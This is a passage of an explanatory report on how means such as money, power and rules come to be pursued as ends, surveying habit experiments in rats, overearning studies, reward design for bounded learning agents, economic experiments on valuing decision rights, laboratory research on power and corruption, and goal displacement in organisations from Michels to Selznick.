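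Under the rule, this is only a mistake about the future, although it looks like conversion. The token was never rewarding in itself, and three disappointing exchanges remove most of its value. A miser's love of money would fade in the same way if he kept going to the shops and finding nothing he liked, but misers stay away from the shops, so the mistake is never corrected. People in power may seldom have it corrected either. An official whose office no longer helps him rebuild hospitals will still get his calls returned, and every returned call supports the value he has learned to put on the office.

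### Spoiling the food

Experimenters test whether animals rely on cached values by teaching them to work for a food, making the food unappealing to them, and then letting them work again. They give no food in this final test, so the animal can't learn about the change by tasting it. An animal that relies on a cached value should keep working, while one that considers what its action leads to should slow down at once because it no longer wants the food.

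In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet while another kind arrived whatever the rats did. They then paired one of the two kinds with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they worked for pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones, so they were acting on knowledge of what the lever produced. A year later Adams reported that this effect depended on how much the rats had practised. Pairing the food with nausea reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but had no detectable effect after 500, when the deliberate action seemed to have become a habit.

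Some learned values can change before new experience corrects them. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge paired the appearance of a lever with a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and their rats learned to avoid the lever. They then made the rats severely salt-deficient, a state the animals had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. The simple rule above can't produce this behavior because it doesn't account for changes in the animal's needs.

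It is less certain that practice makes people's actions habitual in the same sense. Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported in 2009 that it did. Their volunteers pressed buttons for snacks, some on a single day and others over three days, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the volunteers trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not. In 2018, however, Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments, including attempts to repeat this result, in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to a reward losing its value. Four laboratories then ran the test together, following a plan they had registered in advance. Eva Pool and colleagues reported in 2022 that longer training had no overall effect in this joint test, though an exploratory analysis suggested that it might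 have one in people under little emotional stress.

In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues found habits in people by making them respond quickly. They gave volunteers days of practice at matching symbols to keys, then changed some of the matches. The volunteers often pressed the old key when they had to answer in a fraction of a second, but pressed the right one when they had slightly longer to prepare.

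These failures came after only a few days of button-pressing, so they don't rule out habits of command formed over fifteen years in office. But a minister deciding whether to extend his own powers has weeks to think and lawyers to consult, so he is unlikely to act out of habit. Habit can also persist without desire. Adams's rats kept pressing for food they had learned to dislike, which is nearly the opposite of Mill's miser, who wants the coins more each year.

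### Points and chocolates

The studies closest to Mill's subject give people something like money. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) defines a medium as a token that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. The token has no value in itself, but people can trade it for something they want.

In one experiment described in AcaWiki's summary *Medium maximization*, students could work for six minutes and receive a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes and receive a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task, which also earned the flavor most people prefer. A separate group had the same choice with points added. The six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task earned 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 for pistachio. The points had no other use, yet more than half of this group chose the longer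 task and took the pistachio.

The longer task earned about 14 points a minute instead of 10, which made it look like the better deal. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, and they found two other ways a medium can mislead. It can make an uncertain outcome look certain, as when people are sure to earn points but the prize they get for them depends on luck. It can also make shrinking returns look steady, because twice the work earns twice the points even if the second hundred adds very little to the reward. Spiller and Ariely (2020) reviewed this and later work and concluded that people pay attention to a medium beyond what it will do for their final consumption. They related this to an older finding that people respond to the number on a wage or price even when its buying power stays the same.

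These students earned and spent their points in one sitting, so they had no time to grow attached to them. The experiment instead showed a distortion in how people compare two options, which happens much faster than the miser's lifelong change. It adds to Simmel's account by showing that a means can pull people's choices away from the end even when the end is a few minutes off and everyone knows the exchange rate.

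Ten years later Hsee, Jiao Zhang, Cindy Cai and Shirley Zhang studied what they called overearning, giving up leisure to earn more than one needs. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013), their design removed the usual good reasons for doing so. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a key that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for every 120. Participants then had time to eat their chocolates, and they had known from the start that they could not take any home.

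High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. They listened to the saw about 214 times, though 86 times would have earned them everything they ate. Low earners stopped at an average of 2.5 chocolates, after about 300 noises. High earners received six times as many chocolates per noise, but the amount of work differed far less between the groups, as if people had worked until they were tired rather than until they had enough. The researchers called this mindless accumulation. A small surplus would have been sensible, since nobody can know exactly how many chocolates they will want, but a separate group who heard the procedure described put the ideal number at four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

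Two further experiments help show what these people wanted. In one, participants earned jokes that then appeared on a screen over a fixed three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number was about 6.6. Participants who simply started working earned 11.3, while those first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier. In the other, participants earned one chocolate for every ten noises they listened to. Some learned on reaching twelve chocolates that they could earn no more, though they could keep listening. They listened to less noise than participants without a cap and rated themselves happier.

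The overearners kept earning chocolates after they had enough for their goal, so by the simple test they had come to want chocolates for their own sake. Yet asking them a single question stopped most of the overearning. This fits Simmel's lost attention much better than conversion. It also shows that the test can give a false alarm when people carry on because they haven't asked themselves whether to stop. Prompting them to ask is an easy way to find out. It doesn't undo every acquired motive, though. Allport mentions the writer William Leonard, who traced his phobia to a childhood fright from a locomotive and was no less afraid afterwards.

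A different team found overearning again in two laboratory studies, reported in *When enough is not enough* (2020). The first tested 153 people, and the second tested 185 and retested 133 of them. Those retested overearned less the second time, so some had learned from the first, but they didn't stop. People who scored as greedier on a questionnaire overearned more at both sessions. A survey suggested that they did so because they considered the pursuit of wealth more important, not because they minded the work less. Earning may have been closer to an end for them. But the researchers measured greed as a stable trait, so we can't tell from the study whether these people had once wanted money only for what it buys.

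In *Mind over money* (2026), reminders of money increased overearning, and people who first did an eight-minute guided meditation were less affected by them. The meditation result again points to inattention as a cause. The effect of the reminders is less certain, because such reminders did not reliably change behaviour in earlier experiments on thousands of people.

### Why a limited mind may need extra wants

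So far a means that has come loose from its end has looked like an error. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a reason why it may not be. They separated two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one: the measure by which someone judges an agent's whole life, and the reward that guides the agent from moment to moment. For an animal, the measure is its reproductive success, or fitness, and the reward is whatever the animal is built to find good. The best reward function is then the one whose owner ends up with the most fitness:

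R* = the reward function R that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the history of an agent guided by R in one of the environments it might be born into, and F(h) is the resulting fitness. The definition does not require R* to equal F.

Singh and his colleagues searched for the best reward function in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent gained fitness only by not being hungry, but it could not eat while it was thirsty. An agent rewarded only for not being hungry had to learn that drinking would let it eat. The best reward functions they found also depended on thirst, although thirst was not part of the fitness measure. In another world, food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding from the start. Agents with this reward function spent their early lives opening empty boxes, and were ready when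 the food arrived.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, traced the advantage to the agent's limits. Suppose an agent that can plan only three steps ahead stands in a corridor. Food worth 10 points is one step to its right, behind a locked door, and the key is two steps to its left. Fetching the key and returning to the food takes five steps, so every plan the agent can consider is worth nothing and it has no reason to move. If its designer adds a reward of 1 point for picking up the key, the agent goes left. The food is then three steps away, so it comes back and eats. An agent that could plan five steps ahead would fetch the key without the extra reward.

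A designer gives an agent a point for getting a key, so that it will unlock a door and reach food. One day someone leaves the door open, and the agent walks in and eats. It then walks three steps to get the key, which is still worth a point, although there is nothing left to unlock. The agent wants the key as an end because its designer made it that way to get it fed.

If natural selection worked this way, people might want influence directly for a similar reason. Nobody could calculate how every alliance would affect the number of her surviving grandchildren, but someone who liked influence for itself wouldn't have needed to. Hsee's team speculated similarly that overearning might be left over from times when people gathered resources to survive, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The simulations show that such wants can be advantageous, but not that humans have them.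 If someone is born wanting power, it hasn't turned from a means into an end in her own mind, even if it was once only a means to her ancestors' survival.

A later method comes closer to a change within one lifetime. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, gradually adjusted an agent's reward function while the agent was acting, in whichever direction improved the result by the designer's measure. This could make keys rewarding in themselves for an agent that initially got no reward for them. But if keys stopped being useful by the designer's measure, further adjustment would tend to remove that reward, so the change would last only if the adjustment stopped or lagged behind. Nobody has shown that human wants change this way.

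### From food and money to power

In these experiments, researchers could make the means useless. Chocolates were worth nothing after the session, points bought only ice cream, and lithium chloride made rats averse to their pellets. No one can do this to power in general, because it has so many uses. If an office gives its holder ten advantages, each worth 1 point, and he stops caring about the one that first made him seek it, the office is still worth 9. He may keep it because he correctly calculates that it is still useful, rather than because he relies on an outdated stored value or has come to want the office for itself. Experiments on authority can avoid this problem by giving people control over one small task and then making that control useless, but such control is much more limited than an office.

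Habit explains the pursuit of power least well. It leads people to repeat what worked before, but those who hold on to power often have to do something new, such as amending a constitution or finding a different post when their term runs out. Someone who keeps finding new ways to hold on to power must in some sense want it. A stored value could explain this if people plan towards whatever they have learned to value, as the chimpanzee did when it mastered the new lever.

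Inattention probably carries over in part, since an official can spend years on budgets and appointments without asking what they are for. But the question is less likely to stop him than a student with a bowl of chocolates, because opponents and journalists ask it constantly and he has practice in answering. His answer might even be true. Also, no one in the laboratory took chocolates from participants who stopped pressing, whereas a politician who decides he has enough power may lose it to a rival who wants more, as Hobbes saw.

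## Do people want power for its own sake, and does holding it change them?

A minister who clings to office may have wanted power before he had any, or holding office may have changed him. Economists have studied the wish for power by measuring what people will give up to keep authority they do not need. Psychologists have studied the effects of power by giving some people authority and others none, then comparing how they behave.

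### What people pay to stay in charge

People who value authority only as a means should hand it over whenever they would gain more from someone else using it. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this in *The Lure of Authority* with pairs of participants. In each pair, the principal began with the right to choose a project that would pay them both, and could pass that right to the agent. Both then decided how much effort to spend finding out what the projects were worth, and whoever lacked the right could only recommend one. Principals often kept the right when they would have earned more by passing it on. Those who held the right also put in more effort than was profitable, while many of those without it put in less than was profitable.

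Principals might have had ordinary reasons for keeping control, such as a fear that the agent would slack. In 2014 Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz published a way to separate such reasons from the value of control itself. In a simplified version that leaves out the cost of effort, a principal who keeps control succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and she says she would hand it over only to an agent who succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time. She therefore values a 60 per cent chance with control as much as a 75 per cent chance without it. Later the experimenters offer her the same two chances as plain lotteries, with nobody in charge, and ask what sure sum she would accept instead of each. If she would accept 30 for the 75 per cent lottery and 25 for the 60 per cent one, being in charge was worth 5 to her, a fifth of the value of the 60 per cent lottery. Her attitude to risk affects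 both sums, so it cannot explain the gap.

In the actual experiment, the gap averaged about 17 per cent. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment in *The intrinsic value of decision rights* and got a closely matching result. They also tested teams, which on average valued control about as much as individuals did. In an exploratory analysis, the extra value placed on control was large in teams that quarrelled and small in teams that agreed easily.

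Bartling and his colleagues also found that principals valued control more when their interests were more closely aligned with the agent's. We would expect the opposite if people kept control to protect their earnings, because delegating is safer when the agent wants nearly the same thing.

### Power over others or freedom from them

A person with the right to decide gets power over others, but also freedom and protection from interference. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, distinguish these by whose preferences determine whose outcome. A person has freedom if her own preferences determine what happens to her, and power if they determine what happens to someone else. She suffers interference if someone else's preferences determine what happens to her. In a two-person firm where the boss makes every decision, the boss has freedom and power without interference, while the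 subordinate suffers interference and has neither freedom nor power.

Bartling and his colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether their principals enjoyed affecting the agent or disliked being affected. Neri and Rommeswinkel therefore had participants bid for the right to make a final choice that would pay both players, and varied how much freedom, power and interference depended on winning. They measured attitudes to risk in a separate game, because winning the right also made a player's own payment more certain.

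Players valued the right beyond its usefulness to them, by about 20 per cent of the difference between their best and worst outcomes. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 per cent of participants, depending on the treatment and the statistical model. The evidence that people liked having power over the other player was weak. Neri and Rommeswinkel suggest that what looks like a desire for power in politics may be a desire for something else, such as status.

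Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran similar tests in France and Japan. They too found that people valued control for itself, but only self-reliance was a significant motive, not a wish for power or for independence from others. They disagree with Neri and Rommeswinkel about what most people want from control, though neither team found much general desire to rule other people. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don't Patronize Me!*, point to another motive, a preference for being the author of an outcome. They report that a fifth of their subjects rejected interference for reasons other than changing the result.

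In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2019) found that a substantial fraction of participants in their Power Game accepted lower pay in exchange for deciding what another person would receive, although this brought them no material benefit. They argue that generosity, spite and confusion do not explain the choice. Participants valued power more when they determined the other person's outcome directly, and its value also depended on how much discretion they had and on their relationship to the other person. Pikulina and Tergiman think the value of power probably also varies between domains of life.

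These results are compatible if most people mainly want to be left alone and a minority want to control others. An average over all participants could easily hide that minority. The minority would still matter outside the laboratory, because people who want power for itself may try harder to get it. The opening section's example showed that a group making up one in ten entrants can become a majority at the top after a few promotions.

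Even in the Power Game, someone might pay to decide because she cares how much the other person gets. Experimenters have since designed a way to rule out that motive. They first find two ways of dividing money between two strangers that a participant considers equally good. Then they ask how much, if anything, she would pay to choose between them herself instead of leaving the choice to another participant. Since her own earnings don't depend on the choice and she doesn't mind which division the strangers get, anything she pays is for the right to choose.

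This is close to the test the report began with, because the power no longer serves any goal the experimenters can identify. But it measures what people want on the day of the experiment and doesn't show how they came to want it, so a participant who pays to decide may have liked deciding since childhood.

People seem to value a position of power more once they hold it. In a dictator game, one player divides money and the other must accept the division. When experimenters let players trade places, those who already had the power to divide tended to ask more for it than the others would pay. People also ask more for coffee mugs they own than others would pay, so this may have little to do with power.

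### Supervisors and leaders in the laboratory

In his classic 1972 experiment on how power changes people, *Does Power Corrupt?*, David Kipnis asked business students to supervise workers in a simulated company. Half could use institutional powers such as raising pay or dismissing people, and half had to rely on persuasion. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so every supervisor saw the same performance. The students with institutional powers used them readily. They also thought less of their workers' performance than the other students did, and were more inclined to credit it to their own control.

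Kipnis's explanation was that a supervisor who can force people to work stops believing that they work willingly. If that is right, the minister could start to look down on his staff even if his goals for the hospitals stay the same. But the experiment had only 28 supervisors. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reported contrasting results from a pilot that was too small to confirm or overturn the original.

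In two later experiments with larger groups, psychologists at the University of Colorado Boulder randomly assigned about 300 students in total to positions with more or less power (University of Colorado Boulder, 2013). In one, "managers" made a mock hiring decision after "assistants" had listed the applicants' strengths and weaknesses. Students with more power tended to see those with less power as less fully human. Because the psychologists assigned the roles at random, the difference cannot be explained by the kind of people who seek power.

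In *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, Overbeck and Park (2001) had found nearly the opposite. In two role-plays conducted by email, participants in the powerful role were better at telling the less powerful people apart as individuals. In a third study, the researchers weakened this advantage by directing the powerful participants' sense of responsibility towards the organisation and away from the people. This suggests that the effect of power depends partly on what the powerful person is trying to do, and that some of the damage we blame on power can come from a job's having the wrong targets.

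Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues studied leaders who could pay themselves at their followers' expense (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, 2015). Each leader alone decided how much money the group received and who got it. Some choices benefited everyone, while antisocial ones reduced the group's total but increased the leader's share. In a study with 478 participants, giving leaders more followers made them more likely to make antisocial choices, and so did giving them more payouts to choose from.

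A leader can behave worse without any change in her values. Suppose she cares a third as much about a pound her followers lose as about a pound she gains. She turns down an option that would bring her £3 and cost them £12, because she counts their loss as £4. If the experimenters add an option that would bring her £6 at the same cost to them, she takes it. She would go back to behaving well if the new option disappeared.

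In a second study, with 240 participants, Bendahan and his colleagues followed leaders over repeated decisions. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This is better evidence that people change, because the same people chose repeatedly, though they may simply have learned that nobody would punish them. Corruption was highest among leaders who had more power and high baseline testosterone.

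Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, varied how many followers leaders had and how much discretion they were given, and examined their moral reasoning. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way, while those with more discretion were freer to act in their own interest. So opportunity probably explains part of the bad behaviour, and a shift in how leaders think, at least for the length of a session, may explain another part.

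### Does power reveal character?

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues argue in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) that power's effect on people depends on their moral identity, which is how important being moral is to their view of themselves. They surveyed working adults and ran an experiment in which some participants wrote about a time they had felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. Each participant could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. The points were worth chances in a lottery, but if the group took too many, the pool would run out and nobody would get anything.

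Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points on average. Among those who had recalled having power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. If this is right, power makes some people less selfish, so the general claim that power corrupts is too simple.

An article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a similar pattern with cheating. Researchers asked students to come up with either positive or negative thoughts about cheating, on the theory that power makes people trust whatever they are already thinking. Feeling powerful led those with positive thoughts to cheat more and those with negative thoughts to cheat less. On this view, someone who abuses an office already wanted to behave that way but lacked the confidence or the chance before holding it.

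Bendahan's honest leaders are hard to reconcile with this view, since their honesty should have protected them. But those leaders had real control over other people's money, whereas DeCelles's participants only remembered having power, so the two experiments may have measured different things.

It may also matter which part of a high position a person values. In *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018) distinguish power over other people from control over one's own life, and link antisocial behaviour to power over others. Most of Neri and Rommeswinkel's participants wanted something closer to control over their own lives. People may therefore seek high office for a fairly harmless reason but also gain the harmful kind of power.

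### Which findings survive replication

Many experiments on power rely on priming, which means briefly putting people in a state of mind, usually by asking them to write about a time they had power over someone. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) reports one of the best-known results. Participants drew a letter E on their own foreheads, and those primed to feel powerful were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, as if power made them forget other people's points of view.

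This result has not replicated well. FORRT, a group that catalogues replications, lists one attempt, part of the large Many Labs 3 project, and records it as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried the forehead test in person and online in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95 per cent interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no effect, so their data are consistent with no effect or a modest one in either direction.

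Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg found a similar decline in *When those who know do share* (2019), which tested whether powerful people keep useful information to themselves. In their first experiment, with 127 people, power modestly increased withholding, with a correlation of 0.24. The correlation fell to 0.14 in the second experiment and 0.09 in the third, which was the largest. The researchers concluded that power does not undermine sharing.

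Supporters of priming attribute such failures to the difficulty some participants have in recalling a time they had power. Lammers and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, found that recalling power affected confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour mainly when the memory came easily. A student who struggles to think of a time she had power may finish the exercise feeling less powerful than before. This explanation is plausible and testable, but unless researchers measure ease of recall every time, they can use it to explain away any failure.

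The latest meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, support a narrower set of claims:

- Power goes with boldness. A review of more than 400 studies led by Tyler Sabey found that powerful people are more inclined to act and to pursue rewards, mostly because of how power makes them feel, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business, in *Why power makes people bolder* (2026).
- A temporary feeling of power has no clear overall effect on kindness. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 results from 14,871 people and found no significant effect on helping and similar behaviour. The effect did depend on whether other people could see what participants did.
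- Real power also makes people more cautious in some ways. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 261 results and found that holding power makes people feel powerful, which makes them bolder, but that it also directly increases inhibited behaviour.

The last result is another reason to doubt that priming shows how holding office affects people. Recalling a time when they had power may give people the feeling of power without the duties and risks that make an actual manager careful.

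A meta-analysis also reflects the flaws of the studies it includes. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) found that many experiments lacked the neutral group they needed, and that researchers mostly attributed differences to high power. If managers behave worse than assistants, the reason may be that being powerless makes the assistants behave unusually well. The finding that leaders take more when they have more ways to take it is better supported than most, because it comes from research with real payments and an assigned role. The evidence that power causes a general loss of sympathy for others is weaker.

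### An evolutionary hypothesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, suggested in *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008) that people evolved to change when they gain power. A chief who took many wives and gave his children more of the meat would have left more descendants. Nobody would have made him chief if he had announced this plan, and people don't lie well enough to hide such plans reliably.

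Yudkowsky argues that the young rebel who later becomes a self-serving chief was sincere. Natural selection could have favoured people who truly believed that the old rulers were corrupt and that the tribe needed new leadership, and who then served themselves once they were in charge. The rebel's later behaviour has an evolutionary explanation, but he never intended it, even unconsciously.

If the minister fits this pattern, he sincerely wanted to rebuild the hospitals when he took office, and any test of his sincerity then would have confirmed it. But he would later want comfort and advantages for his family, and power would still be a means to them. The hypothesis explains a change in what power is used for better than it explains how power becomes a goal in itself. One reader similarly objected that Hitler and Stalin used their power mostly to gain more of it and to hurt supposed enemies,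 and showed little interest in the luxury they could have had.

Yudkowsky also acknowledged a historical problem with the idea, which he had thought of around 1995, before he knew that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be more egalitarian than farming tribes and are much less likely to have a single chief. If our ancestors had few chiefs for most of their history, selection had fewer chances to shape how chiefs behave. The same pattern could still have benefited influential hunters, but selection for it would have been weaker.

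Several simpler explanations fit the familiar story of the idealist who disappoints everyone. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Does power corrupt?* that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was much the same person before and after he became a billionaire. She thinks he illustrates how corrupt people gain power. Officials may also have more to take than other people, or fewer people checking on them. People might even have evolved to see their rulers as corrupt whether or not they are, which would explain part of the pattern. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that people usually base the claim that power corrupts on all of known history, not only on their own rulers.

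A government could help distinguish these explanations by choosing some officials by lot and secretly offering them the same small temptation before and after they took office. Giving in would have to be equally easy to get away with both times.

| Explanation | Officials chosen by lot | The same secret temptation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved change | Become more self-serving in office | Give in more often afterwards |
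| Selection | Behave as other citizens would | No change |
| Opportunity | Take more as soon as more is available | No change |
| Weak accountability | Take more until someone checks | No change |

Even if officials gave in more often afterwards, the cause might be years of flattery, or the learned values described in the last section. Supporting Yudkowsky's version would require more evidence, such as the same change appearing in very different societies and in people whose sincerity researchers had measured in advance. Bendahan's testosterone result suggests that biology plays some part, but he measured the hormone without changing it. A biological influence also need not be an adaptation for betraying one's followers.

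### What an hour of power can show

Unlike historians, laboratory experimenters can give power to people who never asked for it. If randomly chosen leaders treat others worse than randomly chosen followers do, the kind of person who tends to gain power is not the whole explanation. Experimenters can also vary how many options the same person has and see how she behaves.

The control in these experiments makes them less realistic. Schaerer, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing social power research within organizational behavior*, note that much recent research has taken place in settings with little context, whereas power in organisations is more complex and changes over time. A student who leads three strangers for an hour knows when her authority will end, and she has no staff who depend on her favour or enemies who will prosecute her if she steps down. A ruler may stay in office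 because leaving is dangerous, and someone who saw only his behaviour could mistake this for a love of power.

An hour is also too short for the change Mill described, in which a person slowly comes to love what he first found useful, so not finding it in a laboratory would be weak evidence against it. A bad effect that appears within minutes also may not grow over the years. The leaders in these experiments had no original purpose comparable to rebuilding hospitals. To study the change directly, an experimenter would have to give people authority to pursue a cause they cared about, let them use it for months, and then offer to achieve their goal for them if they gave up the authority.

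## How do organisations founded for a purpose come to serve themselves?

An organisation can outlast everyone who joined it for its original purpose, but it can also drift from that purpose while its members' wishes stay the same. Suppose a charity for homeless people spends half its budget on night shelters and half on a Christmas appeal that hands out blankets. Donors prefer the appeal, and the director lets each programme grow or shrink with the donations it attracts. If the appeal grows by 20 per cent a year and the shelters shrink by 10 per cent, the appeal will take up about 95 per cent of the budget after ten years. The director followed a reasonable rule for keeping the charity solvent. She never thought blankets mattered more than shelters, and nobody on her staff wanted power.

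Between 1911 and 1957, sociologists described several ways such goal displacement can happen in a political party, government offices, a public agency that built dams and a medical charity.

### A revolutionary party with something to lose

The sociologist Robert Michels was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. The party called for socialist revolution and democracy in its programme, and it won about a third of the national vote in 1912. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels tried to show that a few officials had come to rule even this party. He called the general pattern the iron law of oligarchy.

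In the extracts printed as *Oligarchy* (1966), he begins by arguing that ten thousand members can't meet whenever the party has to decide something, so they choose delegates. At first they keep those delegates under close control. The early Italian farm workers' leagues required a chief to win four-fifths of the votes, and he could not negotiate over wages until every member had signed a written authority. Some early English unions chose delegates by rota or by lot. These methods fail when the work becomes difficult. A delegate who must understand tax law needs training, and members with jobs of their own have no time to check what he does.

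The party therefore began training officials, and from 1906 it ran a school for them in Berlin. Michels classified 141 of its students. Fifty-two already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Those who went back tended to resent it, which suggests how attractive a party career had become.

Once in office, leaders knew more than the members about the party's affairs, controlled its newspapers, and had more practice at speaking and organising, as Hugo Drochon explains in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020). Members came to feel they could not manage without their leaders. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in Italy resigned their seats because they disagreed with the rank and file about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three. Michels thought such resignations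 strengthened leaders' authority even when they were sincere.

The few people who rule a party could still be ruling it for the sake of the revolution. Michels attributed the change of purpose to how the officials earned their living. The party paid for the lower-middle-class lives that former factory workers now had. If the government crushed the party, they would lose their income as well as their cause. Drochon quotes Michels's conclusion that the party "gradually becomes an end-in-itself". Michels used this to explain why the European socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, although their doctrine condemned it. He argued that they depended on the national state for their existence and could not risk confronting it.

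Caution could have had the same result even if the leaders cared only about revolution. Suppose a general strike has a 30 per cent chance of success this year, and failure would destroy the party. The party is growing, so the leaders expect a 35 per cent chance next year and decide to wait. The following year they expect 40 per cent, and wait again. Each delay makes sense if the forecast is right, but leaders who always forecast another year of growth will never strike. Their party would look like a machine that keeps its options open and never uses them, even though none of the leaders values waiting for its own sake.

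Writers on Michels disagree about how far he blamed the leaders' motives. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* says he argued that leaders came to value their own status more than the emancipation of the workers, which would be conversion. Another entry, *Michels, Robert*, says he was dissatisfied with explanations based on motives and stressed the organisation's growth, its need for quick decisions and the difficulty of communicating with members. Michels himself wrote that oligarchy comes partly from psychological changes in leaders over their lives, but "still more" from the technical and tactical needs of the organisation.

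The sociologist Max Weber, Robert Michels's mentor, objected to parts of Michels's argument in a letter of December 1910. Weber denied that power always makes people conservative, and gave the Jacobins of the French Revolution as a counterexample. He also thought that domination is mutual. Weber depends on a shoemaker who knows how to make boots, and the shoemaker depends on Weber to pay for them, so each has some power over the other. Party members similarly pay dues and vote, so officials have to give them some of what they want.

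This objection matters because many members apparently wanted better living conditions more than revolution, and Drochon notes that the party's turn towards reform matched the wishes of its rank and file. If so, the leaders departed from the party's written programme but served its members. Whether that counts as goal displacement depends on whether we take the party's purpose from its programme or from its members. Michels, who believed that workers were naturally revolutionary, did not see that he had to choose between the two.

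### Rules that officials come to revere

Elected leaders have obvious reasons to protect their positions. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton described step by step how clerks with little power can also defeat the purpose of their office.

An office works well only if its clerks behave predictably, so it encourages them to feel more strongly about following rules than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The clerks then become attached to the rules themselves and stop asking what they are for. In Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". When a case comes up that no one foresaw when the rules were written, the clerks apply them anyway, and the office fails in that case because of the same habits that usually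 make it efficient.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Byrd's expedition took him out of the country, though he travelled on a ship flying the American flag and stayed at Little America, a base in territory to which the United States had a claim. Officials refused him his papers, explaining that treating Little America as American soil would mean deciding an international question over which they had no authority.

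The officials may have been right, since a naturalisation bureau probably should not settle territorial claims. Their refusal looks the same whether they revered the rule, feared a reprimand or had thought carefully about the limits of their office. Merton recognised that self-interest plays a part, because pensions and promotion by seniority reward people who conform. But he thought pride in the work might matter more, and noted that even pickpockets enjoy pulling off a difficult theft despite the extra risk.

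Clerks with these two motives would respond differently to reform. Those who follow a rule to get promoted would probably change quickly once their managers promoted people for something else. The clerks in the opening section, who closed files while the hospital wards decayed, were of this kind. Clerks who revere the rule would probably resist the change even when resisting hurt their careers. Only this second group has undergone conversion, and they have come to want a procedure for its own sake, with power at most a side effect.

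### Giving up part of the purpose to save the rest

Merton's student Philip Selznick studied how the leaders of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) bargained away part of its work. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to control floods, produce electricity and help develop a poor farming region. Private power companies and many local leaders distrusted it. Its directors responded by saying it would work through the region's own institutions, and they handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges.

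In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick called this strategy cooptation, by which he meant bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to avert threats to its "stability or existence". The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Their support helped protect the TVA, but it also led the TVA to side with the colleges against other federal agencies that did more for poor farmers, and to give up a policy of keeping broad strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

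One of the TVA's disputed choices was to work through demonstration farms rather than encourage the soil conservation districts that some farm groups favoured. A document in the University of Utah's digital collections describes this choice and also praises the technical skill that local people developed with little outside help, so the TVA's preference could have had an agricultural justification as well as a political one.

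Selznick's case differs from Michels's because the TVA did achieve much of what Congress wanted. It built dams and supplied electricity, and directors who refused to compromise might have lost the whole agency. Such a compromise makes sense if the purpose it protects matters more than the one it gives up, but it can outlast the threat that prompted it. Selznick found that the agricultural staff inside the TVA defended the colleges' interests as their own. By the time the agency was secure, some of its employees had reason to oppose taking the farm programme back.

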